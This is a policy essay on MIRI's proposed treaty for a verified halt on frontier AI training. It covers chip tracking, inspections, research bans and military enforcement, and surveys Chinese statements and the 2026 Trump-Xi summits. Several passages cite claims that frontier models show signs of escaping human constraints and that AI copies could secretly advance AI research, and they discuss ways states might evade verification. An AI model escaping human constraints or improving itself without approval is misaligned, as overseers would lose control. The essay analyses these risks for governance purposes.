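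Chip tracking could still work under a treaty, because inspectors would have the right to look inside a customer's boxes, while Nvidia could not make a customer open them. China has also had no reason to stop the smuggling, but as a member it would have to find and declare the smuggled chips. If the Chinese government wanted to cheat, it would surely start with those chips, because American sales records don't show where they are. One percent of the lower estimate would be enough for the thousand-chip cluster in the table. The inspectors' job would get easier over time, since AI chips usually last only a few years and a hidden stock would shrink if its owner could not replace them.

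### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors would then have to distinguish training a new model, which might be illegal, from running an old one, which is allowed. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a model does, so inspectors could require slow cables. They could also install cameras, measure power and heat, and rerun the jobs that an owner had declared. If they still could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Chips that reliably report their own use might take two to five years to develop, and until then inspectors would need to be on site.

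Military and intelligence data centres would get less intrusive checks. Armies would be unlikely to accept stricter ones, but a government could also cheat most easily at these sites.

The bigger problem is that running an existing model may no longer be harmless. MIRI's paper said that, as of August 2025, existing models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance superintelligence research. That judgement is much less convincing since Amodei warned, a year later, about AI's growing ability to build its successors. A laboratory could obey every limit on training while thousands of copies of its best model worked on better algorithms. To catch this, inspectors would have to know what people were asking the models to do, and the paper says such monitoring might become impossible as models improve.

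### Restricting research

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability, by about a factor of three each year on the estimate MIRI uses. MIRI thinks the recent rate is much faster. Even at the slower rate, a developer would need only a twenty-seventh of the compute after three years, so the hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could match today's 10²⁶-operation model in about six weeks instead of 3.2 years. Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

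The agreement would ban or control research into better training methods for general AI, training spread over many sites, and better AI chips and ways of making them. A ban on research would also cover teaching and publishing it. Researchers could still work on specific uses such as drug discovery. Read strictly, the chip rules might also stop Chinese factories from catching up with Taiwan's.

Research is much harder to observe than chips. The draft proposes interviews with researchers, checks on where they work, auditors inside risky organisations, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Developers running monitored training could use only techniques on an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had broken the ban. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies and think that only hundreds of people are critical to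 the most advanced work, few enough for governments to track. But millions of people know the basics, and they concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a different approach to AI undetected. AI models that can do research make this worse, since a secret project would need fewer people who might reveal it.

This is the weakest part of the scheme, and the rest depends on it. If research continues in secret, the limits on compute gradually become ineffective.

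### What happens to a cheat

A country that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, due within five days. It could then request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours of the council's approval. Approval requires consensus, so either superpower could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for the draft, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The earlier draft also avoided this problem, by using majority voting. MIRI's team relies instead on each superpower's own spies and satellites, and on the fact that refusing an inspection would look suspicious.

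If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Members could take these actions against each other or against countries that never joined, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

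Enforcing the agreement by attacking a country's facilities could start a war. MIRI's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium enrichment and the 2025 Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. Iran had no nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both do. If either bombed a data centre in the other, I doubt that a promise not to retaliate would do much to prevent a war.

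MIRI replies that an explicit threat deters better than a vague one. Its *Summary* adds that a country frightened enough of superintelligence might attack with or without a treaty, and that inspections and talks give it something else to try first. That is reasonable, and Aschenbrenner also expects a country that is losing the race to consider attacking. But the register of chip locations would also be a list of targets. MIRI intends this, since it wants chips gathered where other countries could disable them.

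### The comparison with START I

Aschenbrenner thinks a halt on AI would be less stable than the nuclear treaties were. The START I treaty of 1991, one of MIRI's main precedents, is a good test of this claim. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missiles were, shared data from missile tests and allowed hundreds of inspections in the first few years. MIRI's draft borrows many of these measures. But START I also let each country deploy up to 6,000 warheads, so a few hidden missiles would not have mattered.

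MIRI's low limits could provide a similar margin. If superintelligence needs far more than 10²⁴ FLOP and research really has stopped, a small secret project would gain little for years, giving other countries time to find it. This is the best technical answer to Aschenbrenner, because the limits would stop everyone well short of the point where a lead of a few months is decisive.

The comparison with START I fails in two ways. First, better algorithms make it possible to train a more capable model with the same 10²⁴ FLOP, so a fixed compute limit weakens over time in a way that a limit of 6,000 warheads does not. Second, a country that openly left START I would still have faced thousands of enemy warheads, but one that openly left MIRI's agreement with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 12 days. The draft requires a year's notice and makes the departing country give up its large clusters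 and chipmaking equipment. A government determined to break the limits would ignore both rules, leaving only the threat of attack to deter it.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would lengthen breakout time to a decade or more. They decided against it because people would lose the benefits of existing AI. They also mention less drastic safeguards, such as switches that let each superpower permanently disable the other's chips, or keeping important data centres in third countries. The draft leaves these out, although they would do more against an open breakout than inspectors could.

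### Political will and delay

MIRI admits that its agreement would end the United States' lead in AI and that the political will for it does not exist. But it says political will for a policy is often absent "right up until it suddenly isn't", and suggests starting with smaller steps. The United States and China could first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then warn each other of large training runs, and then test verification methods together before agreeing on limits.

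Those steps would take time, and the 2026 version concedes that advances in AI could make the scheme less effective. If the compute needed for a given result fell by two-thirds each year, then after a two-year delay a developer could do with 10²⁴ FLOP what used to take 9 × 10²⁴. To keep the same margin, negotiators would have to cut the declaration limit from 16 H100s to about two, and MIRI already thinks clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably.

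## What Chinese leaders and scientists say, and what the talks have produced

MIRI's proposed agreement, like any other mutual halt, would need China's signature. Chinese leaders have said repeatedly that people must stay in control of AI. They have called for international safety rules and talks with the United States, but have not publicly called for a halt.

### Xi Jinping and the government

President Xi Jinping's statements matter most, because nobody else could commit China to a halt against his wishes. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes him as saying in Washington on 24 September that "we have both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI for good, and that its development should stay "always under human control". He also said that the two countries could continue their dialogue and guard together against misuse, according to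 ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The state news agency Xinhua's account of their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports that he asked for closer coordination against AI's security risks and repeated the point about human control. On both occasions Xi supported talks and some kind of safety rules, but none of these reports has him suggesting that anyone slow down.

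He had gone into more detail at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), the official summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that he called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of encouraging statements, quotes a stronger line from the same speech that the ministry's summary leaves out, about the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

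The stronger line is useful because "loss of control" is less ambiguous than "control". DigiChina's *Forum*, a Stanford University discussion of the speech, notes that "controllability" has long been a theme in Chinese policy, but that it can mean political control or cybersecurity, among other things. A government could stop chatbots from criticising the Party and call that human control, without knowing whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

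Xi also wants China to develop AI quickly. In Shanghai he called this a "rare, historic opportunity" and promoted the AI Plus Initiative, which aims to spread AI through the economy. TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI* (2026) reports that he compared AI to the early internet at his first formal meeting with ministers in 2026, and that Beijing expects better software and wide use at home to make up for foreign restrictions on chips. This policy could continue under a halt to training because China could still spread existing models, though those models would stay behind American ones.

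Government documents combine the same two aims. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for "a widely recognized safety governance framework", a phrase MIRI quotes. On the day China published it, Premier Li Qiang said countries urgently needed to agree on how to weigh AI development against security risks, according to Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025). On 3 November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The plan supports safety rules and international talks, and the legislation would add domestic rules, but neither is a proposal to stop AI development.

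Chinese officials have still thought about the danger that worries PauseAI. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing's AI safety framework warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that mankind must have "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments". Of the officials in MIRI's collection, Zhang comes closest to calling for a halt, but he asked for the ability to stop, and a treaty would require governments to agree to use it.

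Beijing is also willing to interfere with its best laboratories. In July 2026 Reuters reported that regulators were considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, a story that ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* also covers. Such limits would restrict foreigners' access, but Chinese laboratories could keep improving the models.

Xi has promoted the United Nations and a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai as bodies to oversee international AI rules. The German broadcaster DW reports that 29 countries signed the new organization's founding agreement in July, most of them Asian or African, along with Russia, Brazil and a few others. DW does not list the United States among the signatories. Without the United States, the organization could provide the AI training and weather-warning systems that Xi has promised to developing countries, but it could not administer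 a halt to AGI development.

### The warning in *Qiushi*

The starkest language has come from *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", Qing Yuan adds, AI might develop goals people don't expect and might even threaten human survival, and no country could deal with such risks alone.

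Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports his view along with some reasons for caution. Readers may take the essay as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and the Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst of intelligence". Still, the editors seem to have stood by the passage, since *Qiushi*'s website repeated it word for word on 27 November in 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shortened version of the essay without its proposals.

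The proposals are much milder than the warning. 青原 wants safety red lines that nobody may cross, but also room for companies to experiment, and respect for each country's right to choose its own rules. Because rival governments are unlikely to agree on much soon, they should begin with less sensitive subjects:

- climate warnings
- public-health monitoring
- disaster relief
- services that improve ordinary people's lives

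These projects would build trust, and harder agreements could follow. But they are a strange way to address a danger that might threaten human survival, since two countries could cooperate on flood forecasts for years without learning anything about each other's training runs. The essay itself says that technical standards can take years to negotiate while AI changes much faster.

It also blames unnamed countries for destroying trust through export controls and exclusive clubs. In Shanghai, Xi opposed "placing one country's security over that of others". Chinese negotiators would therefore probably ask for fewer chip restrictions in any serious agreement. But Amodei and the think tank IFP want tighter ones to make a slowdown safe for the United States.

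### State media and scholars

In September 2026 the state-run *Global Times* treated the whole American debate about slowing down as an attempt to hold China back. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quotes several Chinese experts who see little difference between the company leaders who wanted to slow down and the officials who refused. They think both groups want to keep the American lead. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, predicted that no company would slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

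Ma worries that America would use a pause to stay ahead, much as Americans worry that China would use one to catch up. Amodei's request for tighter chip controls gives him some reason to. But the article is poor evidence that China would refuse an equal, verified halt, because Amodei hadn't proposed one. One of the other experts, Zhou Mi, said that no country could handle AI's challenges alone and asked for more coordination between major economies.

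The foreign ministry was more careful. Asked about the slowdown debate on 14 September, its spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open development of AI for everyone's benefit. He did not say whether China would slow down if the United States did.

Other state outlets have been friendlier to talks. *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, described AI as a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States (Tian, 2026, *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*). In *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, published in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, Xiao (2026) warned that AI was moving into autonomous weapons and nuclear decision-making, and that time for cooperation was running out. Both articles support talks, which is far short of supporting a halt.

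In June 2026, Anthropic published a report calling for leading laboratories to be able to slow or stop together. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), by a group at Fudan University in Shanghai, gives three practical reasons to doubt a pause. Companies can train models secretly in private data centres, so nobody can easily check that they have stopped. Negotiations would take so long that several generations of models would appear in the meantime. Thousands of start-ups, universities and open-source groups also work on AI, and a pause agreed by the leading companies would miss many of them.

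The third reason is weaker if the largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which is why MIRI's scheme starts with chip factories. The first two resemble MIRI's worries about hidden research and delay. The Fudan authors also point out that Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing three days before publishing its report and has supplied models to American security agencies. These are reasons to suspect Anthropic's motives, but they don't show that its warning is false.

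Their political objection, that "no state is inclined to voluntarily restrict its capabilities," is harder to answer. Aschenbrenner could have written the same thing, and it applies to Beijing as much as to Washington.

### What scientists have signed

Some leading Chinese scientists want a halt. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed the March 2023 open letter calling on laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months. He also signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In April 2026, on a panel with Senator Sanders, he said scientists had no practical way to make superintelligence safe enough.

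The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, have produced joint statements with more specific demands. The Beijing statement of March 2024 sets out red lines, one of which is that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This red line would rule out AI systems that build their successors unsupervised, but people could still build stronger systems. Signatories included Andrew Yao, a winner of computing's Turing Award, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu.

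Yao and Zhang also signed the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. This is close to what PauseAI wants.

These scientists cannot sign a treaty for China, but they are not outsiders. MIRI notes that Yao, Zeng and the policy scholar Xue Lan help to lead China's AI safety institute. In January 2026 the Party's own newspaper, *People's Daily*, published a conversation about superintelligence with Zeng, who had signed a call for a pause, under the title *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is paying attention to superintelligence") (彭 and 曾, 2026). Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* draws on Sheehan's work to argue that ideas from scholars and scientists help to shape Chinese policy before top leaders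 adopt it. If Beijing ever moved towards a halt, these scientists would probably have prepared the arguments for it.

Chinese companies are moving in the other direction. Zhipu, a leading laboratory, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs. Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. If their government thinks the same way, it will see less danger in racing than Zeng does and have less reason to stop.

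### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. Observers expected AI governance to come up in Beijing in May, but the first definite results came from Xi's visit to Washington on 23–25 September. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced both in a few lines.

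CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought regular working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Some compared the incident channel with the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough to report, or what each government would have to tell the other. Without such rules, a government could keep quiet about a dangerous accident and claim it did not qualify.

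The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with China and said that both countries had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese text calls it the "AI Dialogue". CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports that Beijing's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to the new term. Under either name, the dialogue covers AI in general.

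On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Six days later the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. The new restrictions closed part of the loophole Anthropic had complained about. Trump therefore arrived in Shenzhen to discuss shared risks just after his administration had tightened the controls that Chinese officials most resent.

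After meeting Xi on 19 November, Trump told NBC that they had agreed it would be good to have at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day he spoke of "joint guardrails". But EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the 19th, at the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, he rejected global regulation that could control or stifle AI. These positions are compatible only if the guardrails are very light or apply to the two countries alone.

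Bessent gave a more definite account of military AI. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But in the same interview he said both that the agreement covered "any military decisions" and that it covered major military operations. The second version is much weaker, since it would allow a drone to choose its own target in a small attack. Xi had already agreed with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, so a broader promise would be a modest step forward.

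The Chinese account of the meeting is much thinner:

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | A "super intelligence" dialogue, with the next exchange by November | An AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November |
| Incidents (September) | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI incidents |
| Guardrails (November) | Agreement on "minimum guardrails", with no definition | Xi asks for coordination on security risks; no mention of guardrails |
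| Military AI (November) | People must take part in military decisions | No mention |

The September accounts agree on everything except the name, so the evidence for the dialogue and the channel is strong. The only evidence for the November agreements is what Trump and Bessent told American television. Xinhua left them out, perhaps because they were too vague to report or because Beijing did not think it had agreed to them. It did report that Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence".

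The two governments did not agree to pause, slow or cap the training of AI models. They also did not agree on a capability level that would trigger a halt, inspections of each other's data centres or a count of their chips. The United States did not offer to relax its chip restrictions in return for Chinese limits on AI. Reuters expects Trump and Xi to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

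### What the statements are worth

Public statements are weak evidence of whether a government would sign a treaty, because it can make them either way. China is behind in chips and wants fewer restrictions on them, so its government would call for cooperation whether it sincerely feared superintelligence or only wanted to catch up undisturbed.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how little such statements should change anyone's mind. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 20% chance that China would sign and keep a halt, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a willing government would be 1.5 times as likely as an unwilling one to talk about human control as Xi has. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 gives 1.5 to 4, or about 27%. If China instead did something that a willing government was ten times as likely to do, the odds would become 10 to 4, or about 71%. A multiplier that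 large is hard to defend for statements, because an unwilling government could easily make them too.

The *Qiushi* essay is better evidence of real concern than Xi's speeches to foreign guests, which are partly meant to advertise China as a responsible power. The essay appeared in Chinese, in a journal for the Party's own officials, and tells them that a technology their government is promoting might threaten human survival. But a government can be worried and still believe that its safest course is to have the strongest AI itself, as Aschenbrenner believes of the United States.

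The hostile statements deserve the same skepticism. A government that wanted a good agreement might still call the first American proposal a trick because it hoped to get better terms. Public positions can also change quickly. Trump said in late September that he didn't want an AI safety deal with China, and two months later he was talking about joint guardrails.

Statements can still show that a subject is open for discussion. Since *Qiushi* has printed the words, a Chinese official can raise loss of control in a meeting without sounding disloyal or foolish, and American negotiators can quote Xi to his diplomats. The negotiators cannot learn from his words whether China would keep an agreement, because that depends on what its leaders think they could gain by breaking it and whether anyone would catch them.

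Washington has never publicly offered Beijing a mutual halt, so Beijing has never had to accept or refuse one. American officials could test Beijing's willingness to cooperate sooner with smaller requests, such as asking China to report a serious accident at one of its laboratories through the new channel, or to let foreign experts count the chips in a single data centre. China could reasonably ask for the same in return, and after Trump's speech in Shenzhen it is unclear which government would refuse first.
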